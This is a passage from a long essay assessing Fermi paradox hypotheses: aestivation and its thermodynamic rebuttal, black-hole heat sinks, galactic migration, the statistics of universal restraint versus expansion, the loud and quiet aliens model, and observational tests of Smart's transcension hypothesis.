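A dormant civilization is hard to detect because it does almost nothing and so gives off almost no heat. But Sandberg and colleagues assume that these civilizations first expand over a large volume of space to secure its matter, and only then go dormant, leaving machines to stop anyone else from wasting it. Aestivation is thus a form of the expansion hypothesis in which the expansion is brief and the energy use comes later.

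The guards may have little reason to put out the stars, even if energy is so valuable. Over its whole life, a star like the Sun radiates away only about 0.07 percent of its mass. If a civilization can eventually turn matter directly into energy, it loses so little by letting the stars shine that stopping them isn't worth the trouble. This would answer the obvious objection that the stars are still burning.

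### Why waiting gains little

The physicist Charles Bennett, who helped to found the thermodynamics of computing, rejected this reasoning with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They explain that Landauer's limit is correct, but that it gives the minimum energy needed to send entropy to one particular place. A computer can send entropy to anything that has room for more of it, not only to the background radiation.

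They call this room negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the sky. Suppose a civilization has a litre of water at 80 °C and another at 20 °C. A perfect engine running on the temperature difference could power a device that moves entropy from a computer's memory into the cooler water. By the time both litres had reached 50 °C, the computer would have erased about 4 × 10²⁴ bits. The calculation doesn't involve the temperature of outer space, so the result would be the same today or in a trillion years.

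The present universe is full of such differences, with its hot stars, cold planets and large amounts of unburned fuel. Sandberg and colleagues in effect assumed a store of energy that could do enormous amounts of work but absorb no entropy. Bennett and colleagues show that the case for waiting holds only under that assumption.

Waiting does help in one situation. If a civilization has used up every internal difference, so that all its matter has the same temperature *T*_R, it can get more work only from the difference between that matter and the colder sky. With a heat capacity *C* and a sky at temperature *T*, it can erase

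N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits. Matter at 30 kelvin under a sky at 3 kelvin gives 6.7 in the last bracket. Under a sky at 0.003 kelvin it gives about 9,990, or 1,500 times as many erasures. A civilization that kept using the difference as the sky cooled would forfeit this gain, because it would never let a large difference build up.

But a civilization reaches that situation only after it has collected and exhausted all the matter it can get. Until then, it could even trap some of today's background radiation in an insulated box and use the box as a second reservoir once the sky outside had cooled. Bennett and colleagues therefore argue that a cooling universe, which was meant to explain why aliens are quiet, gives them an extra reason to expand and collect as much matter as possible, including matter with no other use.

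Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* adds that computing slowly is more efficient, because the energy an operation wastes is roughly inversely proportional to the time it takes. But a civilization that wants to run slowly for as long as possible should start at once. It would also need to keep some machines active to watch for attackers.

Both sides assume idealized engines. Real machines leak heat, and heat lost to today's sky can't be recovered, so a civilization with leaky equipment might still gain something by waiting. Bennett and colleagues also admit that their model of the sky as an endless heat bath is crude and could fail in the very distant future. Even so, they have removed the main reason for doing nothing now, which was the supposed gain of 10³⁰ from waiting.

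### Black holes as heat sinks

A civilization that wanted cold surroundings could have them today at a large black hole. A black hole of mass *M* has a temperature of ħc³/8πGMk. Dai (1997) proposed in a mailing-list post, *the ultimate refrigerator*, that advanced civilizations would use black holes to cool their computers. An insulating shell around the hole would keep out the warmth of space, and everything inside would eventually cool to the hole's temperature. Sandberg replied the next day that he liked the idea, but that the hole's small surface would limit how much entropy it could absorb per second.

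Radiated heat grows with the fourth power of temperature, so a very cold computer can shed very little. A shell at a ten-millionth of a kelvin around a black hole with the Sun's mass could radiate enough heat for at most a few thousand erasures a second, while an ordinary laptop performs billions of operations a second.

Hanson objected to Dai's reasoning on the same grounds that he and his co-authors later used against aestivation, and in January 1998 Dai agreed. But Hanson thought civilizations would want black holes anyway, because they are by far the largest source of negentropy. The entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, as its memory does. One with the Sun's mass holds about 10¹⁹ times as much entropy as the Sun, so turning matter into black holes creates enormous room for discarded bits. In a 2014 post, *for the fermi paradox fans*, Hanson suggested that the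 time needed to build and exploit huge black holes is the strongest limit on how soon a civilization can spend its negentropy.

A black hole can also act as the cold side of an engine, with the background radiation as the hot side, but this yields very little power today. *Life under a black sun* considers an Earth-sized planet from which a black hole looks as large as the Sun does from Earth. Its inhabitants could extract about 910 watts. On the closest stable orbit around a non-rotating black hole, they could get 200 megawatts, enough for a few small towns. A complete shell around a black hole of one solar mass would yield about 250 watts, according to *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021). Hundreds of billions of years from now, the sky will be colder than the black holes, which will then be the hot side.

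Black holes are more useful as a place to put waste heat from warm machinery. A room-temperature shell around a black hole with the Sun's mass could radiate about 340 billion watts into it, around seven times what the world's data centres now use. The Milky Way's central black hole could absorb some 6 × 10²⁴ watts in the same way, or 1.6 percent of the Sun's output. None of that heat would come back out for an extremely long time. If a civilization wants to stay hidden, this is probably the best physical reason for it to settle near a black hole, and nobody would have to go inside.

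### Moving outward to the cold

Ćirković and Bradbury's *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* also starts from Landauer's limit, but its civilizations move to colder regions of space instead of waiting for the universe to cool. Starlight warms any solid object between the stars, and it weakens with distance from the galaxy's centre. In the outermost regions, where nearly all the stars lie on one side, an object's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the centre. The number of bits a computer can process per joule is inversely proportional to its temperature, so a computer four times as far out can be twice as efficient, until the cosmic background radiation keeps it from getting any colder.

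Computing civilizations should therefore migrate toward the galactic rim, where supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are also rarer. Astronomers would overlook them because they are compact, waste little, and are far from where most searches have been made. Ćirković and Bradbury compare them to city-states, in contrast to the empires that other writers expect. Smart's civilizations are just as compact and as devoted to computing, but he expects them to seek the greatest possible density rather than regions where matter is sparse.

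The gain from moving seems too small to explain a general migration. Ćirković and Bradbury give the energy density of starlight near the Sun as 7 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹³ for the cosmic background. In this region, a large black object far from any star and with no power source of its own would settle at about 3.5 kelvin. Moving it to where only the background remained would make it at most 30 percent more efficient. Ordinary matter in the galaxy's disc also thins out by a factor of about 2.7 every 10,000 light years, so it would be about a twentieth as dense 30,000 light years further out. Bennett and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a computer that can put its entropy elsewhere doesn't need cold surroundings.

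Ćirković and Bradbury acknowledge that their most controversial assumption is that all advanced civilizations will want to make their computing as efficient as possible. In his later review, Ćirković judges that the migration idea modestly violates the rule that a good answer to the paradox should not require many separate civilizations to behave alike.

### Which versions could fail a test

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Lem's engineered laws of nature would look just like ordinary laws, and Tsiolkovsky's superreason could look like anything or nothing. An empty galaxy would also lack technological signatures, so their absence can't support Vinn's claim that it is "not evidence of absence, but evidence of maturity". If astronomers did detect a signal, Vinn could reply that it came from a civilization still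 in its technological stage. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* has the same difficulty, since it treats the paradox as a question of how well humans can detect other civilizations.

Vafa's proposal is partly testable, because it requires extra dimensions. Physicists have looked for large ones at the Large Hadron Collider and in laboratory measurements of gravity over distances of less than a tenth of a millimetre, and have found none. Smaller or less accessible dimensions could still exist. Finding them would not show that any civilisation had moved into them.

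To test the migration hypothesis, astronomers could search the outer disc for compact objects only slightly warmer than their surroundings. These would be hard to find, so a failed search would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis. A civilization that used a very large cold sink might be easier to spot. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) points out that anything colder than the cosmic background, including a big enough black hole, would appear as a patch of missing microwaves.

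Aestivation makes the most specific predictions. Sleepers who cared about their future supplies would prevent processes that permanently lose matter, such as galaxy collisions, which fling stars, gas and dark matter into intergalactic space. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that moving a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would give off about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as much light as the Sun, or some ten thousand times the output of the Milky Way. Astronomers see many collisions but no such manoeuvres. Sandberg and colleagues accept that this limits how many civilizations in the surveyed universe can be saving up all forms of mass and energy. The observations don't exclude sleepers who valued only ordinary matter, because they would lose too little in a collision to bother preventing it.

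## Whether every civilization would turn inward

A civilization may have good reasons to settle near a black hole or compute quietly at home, but these reasons explain the silent sky only if almost every civilization acts on them. Smart himself reports the objection that a few civilizations may roam the galaxy whatever the others decide, and he borrows David Brin's comparison of them to biker gangs. Given time, one such civilization could fill the galaxy. This is probably the most serious objection Smart faces, because it would stand even if he were right about black holes and computing.

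The reasoning is older than the transcension hypothesis. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart considered ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. If the crews lost no time between trips, they would cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years, so Hart took the absence of visitors as evidence that nobody else is out there. A few years later the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the crews with von Neumann probes, machines that copy themselves from the materials they find at each star. A civilization would have to build only the first few, which would then need no further attention. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that such probes could spread like an infection, and that advanced civilizations would know better than to build them. But that answer also fails if even one careless civilization builds them.

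### The price of spreading

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates the resources a civilization would need to send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. In the paper's plan, machines take apart Mercury, which holds less than 0.1 percent of the mass of the Sun's planets, and turn half of it into mirrors and solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the project grows exponentially and uses up the planet in about 31 years.

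Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build other machines from an asteroid. Nobody knows how to make one, but Armstrong and Sandberg note that an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered device that builds a factory for making more acorns. Most of the probe's mass is a rocket for slowing down on arrival. The table shows how long collectors surrounding the Sun would take to gather the launch energy.

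| Rocket | Probe mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Time to gather the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, gathering the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

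Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumption about the dust between galaxies one of their weakest. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade, so they allow 40 probes for each galaxy. The number required rises exponentially with the amount of dust, and with ten times as much, their formula gives more than 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. Dust would be much less of a problem for slower probes, which a civilization could use if it wanted to settle only its own galaxy.

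Easy travel between galaxies also makes the objection harder to answer. At half the speed of light, probes that set out two billion years ago could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies, so a civilization that didn't turn inward could have come from outside the Milky Way.

### The odds that nobody expands

Suppose that there are *N* civilizations, that each has a chance *p* of expanding, and that they decide independently. The chance that none of them expands is

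(1 − p)^N

When *N* is large, this is close to e^(−Np), so there is an even chance of silence when *p* is about 0.69/N. Smart has guessed that *N* is between 2 and 2 million for our galaxy and its neighbours, but he has also used a range of 2 million to 2 billion.

| Civilizations | Largest *p* for an even chance of silence | Largest *p* for a 99% chance of silence | Expanders if one civilization in 1,000 expands |
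|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.005 | almost certainly none |
| 2 million | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 |
| 2 billion | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 2 million |

If there are millions of civilizations, their restraint has to be nearly perfect to explain an empty sky. Modest restraint would be enough if there were only two, but an empty sky would then hardly be surprising anyway. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes the same point about self-destruction, which would do little to resolve the paradox even if it removed 99 percent of civilizations.

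Smart's analogy with embryos doesn't support restraint this reliable. If exceptions were as rare as losses at the end of pregnancy, about 0.1 percent, there would still be about 2,000 among two million civilizations. Some of them might stay in ordinary space without spreading. But if each had even a one in a hundred chance of spreading, we would expect about 20 to do so, and the chance that none did would be about one in 500 million.

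The calculation also treats a civilization as a single decision-maker, an assumption that favors Smart's hypothesis. Armstrong and Sandberg list groups on Earth that might start colonizing space if they could afford it, from some religious movements to members of the British Interplanetary Society. Others might leave to escape a government they hated, and that government might send probes ahead to stop them. If each civilization contained a thousand groups able to launch probes, the permitted chance for each group would be a thousand times smaller than the table's figure for a whole civilization.

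### A shared constraint

Smart replies that civilizations don't decide independently. He thinks development constrains them all in the same way, and does so more reliably as they advance because of what he calls developmental immunity. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic. Nobody has ever run 100 metres in eight seconds, for example, because all human legs have similar limits, not because billions of people each happened to fail.

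If *s* is the probability that a constraint holds back every civilization, the chance of silence becomes

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^N

When *N* is in the millions and *p* isn't tiny, the second term is close to zero, so the chance of silence is about *s* however many civilizations there are. Sandberg and colleagues use a similar formula to allow for a systematic reason why astronomers might fail to recognize aliens. Smart's explanation therefore can't be ruled out by the number of civilizations alone, but it depends entirely on *s*, and his evidence for a universal constraint is the analogy between universes and organisms.

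No known law of physics keeps probes at home in the way that human muscles rule out an eight-second sprint, so Smart's constraint must act on what civilizations want, whatever their biology and history. Armstrong and Sandberg cite his paper as an example of a "convergence hypothesis" and conclude that the convergence it requires is so thorough that it is "perhaps stretching credulity".

Civilizations might also converge through reason, since logic is one of the few things that distant civilizations must share. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* reports a 2026 argument by Sergey Popov that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop galactic expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. But rationality governs how an agent pursues its goals and leaves most of the goals open. An AI that wants to preserve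 knowledge or study other living planets could have a rational case for sending probes.

Bostrom's 1998 prediction of a spherical wave of colonization relied on the same distinction. He thought it was a mistake to assume that a sufficiently intelligent mind would abandon its purpose for a worthier one. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole aim of turning the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, though it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. A mind with such an aim would always have a use for more matter.

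Smart can point out that not every aim is served by more territory. If a mind wants to think quickly, a computer ten light years away is nearly useless, since each exchange of signals takes twenty years. Many minds might stay compact for this reason. He can also say that human goals have changed as societies developed, so Bostrom's fixed purposes may be unusual. Both points help explain why a civilization might turn inward, but Smart needs the goals of nearly all civilizations to converge, while Bostrom's prediction has to hold for only one.

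### A rule against messages

Smart's second reply is that advanced civilizations would refuse, on moral grounds, to send one-way messages, because a message from a far older culture would turn its recipients into copies of the sender. A young civilization that received a finished science would have little reason to work out its own. That would end a separate line of thought, and the sender would lose the chance to learn something new from it later. A two-way conversation might do less damage, but across 1,000 light years a question and its answer take 2,000 years.

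Smart's account gives a motive for the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973. Ball suggested that advanced civilizations know about us and deliberately leave us alone, much as people leave animals alone in a nature reserve. For Smart, they would do so to protect the originality of young cultures as well as their safety. The concern is plausible, because contact with a more powerful society on Earth has often destroyed languages and ways of thinking, even where the newcomers meant well.

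But a civilization could be visible without sending messages. A rule against messages would still allow it to build solar collectors around a lifeless star, and their waste heat could give it away. Smart could widen the rule to forbid settlement too, on the grounds that settlers use up places where new cultures might have arisen. Every civilization would then have to discover, accept and keep this wider rule, so the objection about a single exception would apply again.

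An enforced rule wouldn't need such agreement. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an early civilization that places probes throughout a region and programs them to stop anyone else from building more. A single decision-maker could set the policy once, and later civilizations would have to obey whether or not they shared its values. This is probably the most workable form of the zoo hypothesis, but it doesn't help Smart's case much, because the enforcing civilization would itself have expanded, and its machines would have to be in ordinary space, close enough to police us.

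### Growing out of expansion

Smart argues that expansion would be a short phase. An expanding civilization would keep improving its computers, and within a few centuries it would turn inward like all the others.

Even the lower end of Smart's 250 to 600 years would be long enough to carry out Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which the collectors take about 31 years to build and the launches require a few hours of sunlight. The probes would continue even if their builders lost interest soon after the launches. Smart would have to argue that the probes also develop and turn inward, but a machine that copies fixed instructions with good error correction doesn't have to develop.

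Settlement could keep spreading even if colonies eventually turn inward, just as an epidemic spreads although every patient recovers, provided each patient infects more than one other person on average. If each colony lasts 400 years and founds two more before it loses interest, the number of colonies doubles with every generation. At a tenth of light speed, a ship reaches a star ten light years away in a century, which leaves time for several launches.

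If each colony founds fewer than one new colony on average, the wave of settlement dies out. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis modeled settlement using percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous solid. When ships have a limited range and many colonies never send any, settlement can leave large parts of the galaxy empty, and the Solar System may lie in one of the gaps. This position is easier to defend than Smart's because it allows some civilizations to expand and requires only that their colonies often stop. It applies less well to probes that fly directly to distant targets, since those don't depend on a chain of colonies.

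Selection may also keep civilizations from outgrowing expansion. Robin Hanson has argued that when settlers advance in short hops, the colonies that move on fastest start the most new colonies, so the culture at the frontier evolves to favor speed, and settlers use up whatever they find. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a civilization can reach almost every star in two or three generations of probes, which gives this kind of evolution little time to work. They may be right about the settlers' values, but a simpler kind of selection needs no generations. If some civilizations spread and others don't, those that spread will occupy most of the space, even if they were few at the start.

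### Loud and quiet civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of the universe based on this asymmetry. In the model, civilizations are "loud" if they expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control, and "quiet" otherwise. Smart's civilizations would be quiet, as would any that died young or never left home.

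The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared oddly early. If a civilization requires *n* very unlikely steps, a planet's chance of completing them within a time *T* is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many small stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, so most civilizations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues propose that loud civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising in their territory, so a civilization that sees an empty sky must have arrived early.

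"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In its model, astronomers see none of them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Their frontiers follow so closely behind their light that they would already have reached most places from which they could be seen.

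The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. Hanson and colleagues suppose that loud civilizations begin as quiet ones. The more quiet civilizations there are for each loud one, the lower the chance that any given one makes the change. With a middle estimate for the number of hard steps, the ratio has to exceed:

- 1,000 to 1 before we should expect even one other quiet civilization active at a time and place from which its light could be reaching us now;
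- 10,000 to 1 before we should expect that another has ever existed in our galaxy;
- 10 million to 1 before we should expect one active in our galaxy now, if quiet civilizations last a million years.

The expected number rises in proportion to the ratio. If the Milky Way had produced two million quiet civilizations, as the upper part of Smart's guess roughly suggests, the ratio would have to be more than 20 billion to 1. This requirement is far stricter than the one in the earlier table, partly because the model includes expanders from other galaxies.

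Hanson and colleagues do not prove that loud civilizations exist. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming one, and they exclude the zoo hypothesis by assumption. If Smart is right that the chance is practically zero for every civilization, their model describes nothing real. But the model can explain the silence even if some civilizations are loud. In it, each loud civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so the nearest one could exist and still be too far away to have reached us.

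In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a Centauri Dreams review named after the paper it discusses, Moore (2022) objects to explanations that rest on behaviour, because aliens should be at least as varied as life on Earth and have no reason to share one motive. One reader replied that expansion itself is a suspiciously human motive, and asked whether there are "grabby octopi". The reader has a point, since variety guarantees an expander only if expansion is among the things that technological species tend to want, and humans are the only known technological species. Another reader answered, correctly, that the model doesn't require expansion to be typical, but this leaves open how rare expanders are.

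### Inward and outward at once

A civilization might both turn inward and spread, though Smart presents them as alternatives. Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of light speed would take about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in two seconds. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star system within 100 light years.

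Ivliev argues that a civilization should send such probes as a backup whenever the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value it places on its survival, exceeds the cost of the probes. Since that cost is so small, he thinks a civilization would turn purely inward only if it faced no danger at all or did not care about its long-term future.

That conclusion is too quick, because the calculation leaves out the chance that a backup would work and whether the civilization would regard a small archive near another star as its own survival. It also omits the danger that the probes might change and come back as rivals. A cautious civilization could care very much about its future and still decide not to send probes. But the calculation will give different results for different civilizations, and Smart's hypothesis requires nearly all of them to reach the same answer.

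Quiet probes also weaken the biker gang objection to Smart, which they are meant to support, because that objection assumes we would notice civilizations that expand. If expanders send small, mostly dormant machines, the galaxy could be full of them and look much as it does. Ivliev still concludes that no old civilization with this ability arose near enough to reach us, since he thinks we would probably have found at least a few traces. If he is wrong about the traces, we can learn little from the silent sky about whether civilizations expand, and Smart has less to explain.

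### Whether the silence needs an explanation

All these arguments assume that the galaxy ought to have many civilizations. People usually reach that conclusion with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here *N* is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy and *R\** is the number of stars that form each year. The next factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets for each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, and the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence. The last two are the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable and the number of years they remain detectable.

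Sandberg and colleagues object to using a single best guess for each factor. In their example, nine factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average of each is 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an expected 100 civilizations and a chance of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ that there are none. But drawing each factor at random from its range, many times over, leaves the galaxy empty in 21 percent of cases, because several low draws together are enough to make life extremely rare.

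The blog Slate Star Codex illustrates the error with a thought experiment. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising, because the chance of that is one half.

For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues put most of the uncertainty into the origin of life. The rate at which life arises from nonliving chemistry might be high or extremely low, so their estimate spans hundreds of powers of ten. The mean number of civilizations in a galaxy like ours comes out at 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations, they give a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure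 to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The highest figures come from the absence of interstellar settlers, which is strong evidence that we are alone only if civilizations tend to settle other stars.

This result makes the silence much weaker evidence for transcension than it seems. Suppose someone starts with a 1 percent belief that every civilization turns inward and disappears, and accepts the 52 percent chance that we are alone. Suppose also, in Smart's favour, that any other civilizations would certainly be visible if he were wrong. The silence then raises the belief to

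0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.52) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percent. Whatever the starting belief, it can't quite double. Had the same person been sure that the galaxy was full of life, the silence would have made transcension, or something equally thorough, almost certain.

The 52 percent figure depends on judgement, particularly about the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues instead recombined other researchers' published guesses, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy fell to 30 percent, in which case the silence could roughly triple someone's belief in transcension. Their main calculation also assumes that at least one intelligent species in a hundred becomes detectable. They admit that their conclusions could change if that fraction were radically uncertain, as a supporter of Smart would say it is.

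A principle of probability called the "self-indication" rule could help Smart more, though philosophers disagree about whether anyone should use it. Under this rule, people should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like themselves each one implies. In the coin example, this makes heads overwhelmingly likely, because heads creates so many more observers. Applied to the galaxy, the rule favours a universe with many young civilizations that see no sign of others, as Smart describes. It would also favour a galactic zoo or widespread self-destruction for the same reason.

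Biological evidence could settle more of the question than philosophical argument. If scientists found life on Mars or under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, and could show that it had started independently of life on Earth, it would be very hard to believe that life starts extremely rarely. The lack of any sign of other civilizations would then be surprising again, unless some later step, such as the evolution of complex cells or intelligence, were rare enough to explain it.

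## What astronomers could observe

Besides a silent sky, Smart predicts signs that astronomers could look for. If civilizations turn inward on a schedule, their radio noise should also start and stop on a schedule, and a planet that has become a black hole should still pull on its star. In Universe Today's *beyond fermis paradox xi the transcension hypothesis*, he restates two of these predictions, a "missing planets problem" and accidental signals "winking out" as their senders mature. Confirming such specific predictions could support his hypothesis more than the silence does, because many other explanations also fit a silent sky.

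### Signals that stop after 200 years

A leakage signal is radio, television or radar emission that escapes a planet unintentionally. Smart gives such signals a life of about 200 years, and expects 20 to 20,000 detectable ones from 2 million to 2 billion civilizations. If *N* civilizations arise at a steady rate over a span of *T* years and each leaks for *L* years, the average number of signals passing Earth at any moment is

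NL/T

Distance does not affect this count. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII* describes a 2018 model by Claudio Grimaldi, Frank Drake and others in which each civilization's broadcasts form an expanding shell. The shell's thickness in light years equals the number of years the civilization spent transmitting. A shell 200 light years thick takes 200 years to pass Earth, however far away it started.

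Smart's figures require *T* to be 20 million years, which is very short for a galaxy whose rocky planets formed over billions of years. In 2001 the astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated that the average Earth-like planet is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If *T* is two billion years, Smart should expect between 0.2 and 200 signals, a hundredth of his figures.

Most of these civilizations would be too far away for us to detect. An optimistic range for detecting radio leakage like ours is 300 light years, and only about one in a million of the galaxy's stars is that close.

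| Civilizations | Signals, 20-million-year span | Signals, 2-billion-year span | Of the latter, within 300 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 | 0.2 | 0.0000002 |
| 2 billion | 20,000 | 200 | 0.0002 |

Even if there were 20,000 signals across the galaxy, the chance that one of them was close enough for us to detect would be only about one in fifty. Failing to hear any leakage is therefore almost no evidence for or against Smart's hypothesis.

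### How far leakage carries

The best instrument for this search will be the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a pair of radio telescopes under construction in Australia and South Africa. Siemion, Benford and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence with the Square Kilometre Array* that it could detect a missile-warning or air-traffic radar 33 light years away in under 15 minutes. In one minute it could detect a transmitter like the planetary radar at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, from about 330 light years away. The Arecibo radar was 2,000 times more powerful than those other radars, allowing for how tightly each focused its beam.

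Ordinary broadcasts are harder to detect. Forgan and Nichol (2010), in *A Failure of Serendipity*, accept an earlier estimate that the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) could pick up human-like radio leakage from about 300 light years away. *On the abundance of extraterrestrial life after the Kepler mission* (2014) uses 100 light years, which makes the searchable volume 27 times smaller. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) rejects the 300-light-year estimate because it depends on adding up a steady signal over a long time, and Earth's leakage isn't steady. According to the paper, a large existing dish such as Parkes in Australia could not detect our television even from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

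Radio signals from mobile phone towers are even fainter. *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) finds that the next generation of telescopes would need to be several orders of magnitude more sensitive to detect them from nearby stars.

Searches so far have found nothing. In 2020 the Breakthrough Listen project reported on 1,327 nearby stars. It could have detected a narrow-band transmitter 160 light years away with about a tenth of the Arecibo radar's power, but only if the beam pointed at Earth during the observation.

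Suppose astronomers eventually detected 200 signals with an average life of 200 years. About one a year would stop, whether every signal lasted exactly 200 years, as on a developmental schedule, or some lasted 20 years and others 1,000. To distinguish these cases, astronomers would have to detect signals as they began and then wait two centuries.

Astronomers would also have to find out why the signals stopped, because a civilization can go quiet without turning inward. Abraham Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, told Universe Today that Earth has become quieter because people now use cables and optical fibre and have given up the powerful missile radars of the Cold War. He also said that existing telescopes could detect such radars throughout the Milky Way, which is hard to reconcile with the 33 light years that Siemion and colleagues calculate for the SKA. Forgan and Nichol assume that civilizations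 go quiet after about 100 years because their equipment improves, and put the chance that two of them overhear each other at about one in ten million.

Other writers expect civilizations to be detectable for an even shorter time. Koberlein's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink* reports the astronomer Michael Garrett's argument that rapid technological change could cut the detectable period to a decade or two. Centauri Dreams' *cellular cosmic isolation when the universe seeds life but civilizations stay silent* (2026) suggests 50 to 200 years, and leaves open whether civilizations then turn inward, destroy themselves or hide. Their signals would disappear in each case. Earth itself may not be going quiet, since the simulation of mobile towers predicts that leakage will grow as 5G networks use more of the radio spectrum.

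### An inner ring with too little life

The inner parts of the galaxy's disc acquired the heavy elements needed for rocky planets before the outer parts, so the inner habitable planets should on average be older. Smart expects many of their civilizations to have left already, so he predicts a "galactic transcension zone", an inner ring with fewer living planets than one would expect from its age and chemistry.

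To find evidence for the transcension hypothesis, astronomers would need to look for combinations of gases that are hard to explain without life, such as oxygen and methane, on rocky planets at many distances from the galaxy's centre. They can barely begin to do this for the nearest ones. With the James Webb Space Telescope, they have concentrated on TRAPPIST-1, a small red star 40 light years away with seven rocky planets. In 2023 astronomers measured how much infrared light disappeared when the innermost planet passed behind the star. They found that its day side is about 230 °C, roughly what they would expect from bare rock with no air to carry heat to the night side. In 2025 two teams published results from four transits of the fourth planet, which is at a suitable distance for liquid water. They excluded a thick hydrogen atmosphere but could not tell whether the planet has any other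 kind.

A similar system 5,000 light years closer to the galaxy's centre would look about 16,000 times fainter. A survey would also need many planets. If a tenth of suitable planets normally have life, astronomers would have to examine 29 in the ring and find them all lifeless before the probability of getting that result by chance fell below 5 percent. No planned telescope could carry out such a survey.

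A lifeless inner ring would also have other explanations. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are more common there and might sterilize planets before any civilization arose. Alternatively, advanced civilizations might have left for the cold outer disc, as Ćirković and Bradbury would expect. Finding life as often on old planets in the inner galaxy as on younger ones further out would be more informative, because it would rule out Smart's zone.

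### Planets that pull but cast no shadow

If a civilization compressed a planet into a black hole, the star would keep wobbling as before, but the planet would no longer measurably dim the star when it passed in front. Seen from far away, Jupiter dims the Sun by about 1 percent when it passes in front, but a black hole of Jupiter's mass would have a radius of only 2.8 metres. Its gravity would focus a little extra starlight toward the observer, and at Jupiter's distance from the Sun this would make the star about 18 millionths brighter for a day or so every twelve years.

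Astronomers already know of many planets that pull on their stars without dimming them, nearly always because the orbit is tilted from our line of sight. Only about one observer in 200 would see a planet in an orbit like Earth's cross its star, because the orbit has to lie within about a quarter of a degree of the observer's line of sight.

The European satellite Gaia can measure the tilt by tracking a star's movement across the sky. According to *Love Is in The Air* (2026), Gaia's third data release, based on 34 months of observations, contains more than 1,800 candidate companions too light to be stars. Astronomers have confirmed five of them with CARMENES, a spectrograph in Spain that measures a star's motion toward and away from Earth. But Gaia usually leaves the tilt uncertain by a few degrees, far too much to predict that a particular planet will cross its star. Astronomers could count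 transits instead. If all 1,800 companions had orbits the size of Earth's, about eight should transit, or about four if half were black holes. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

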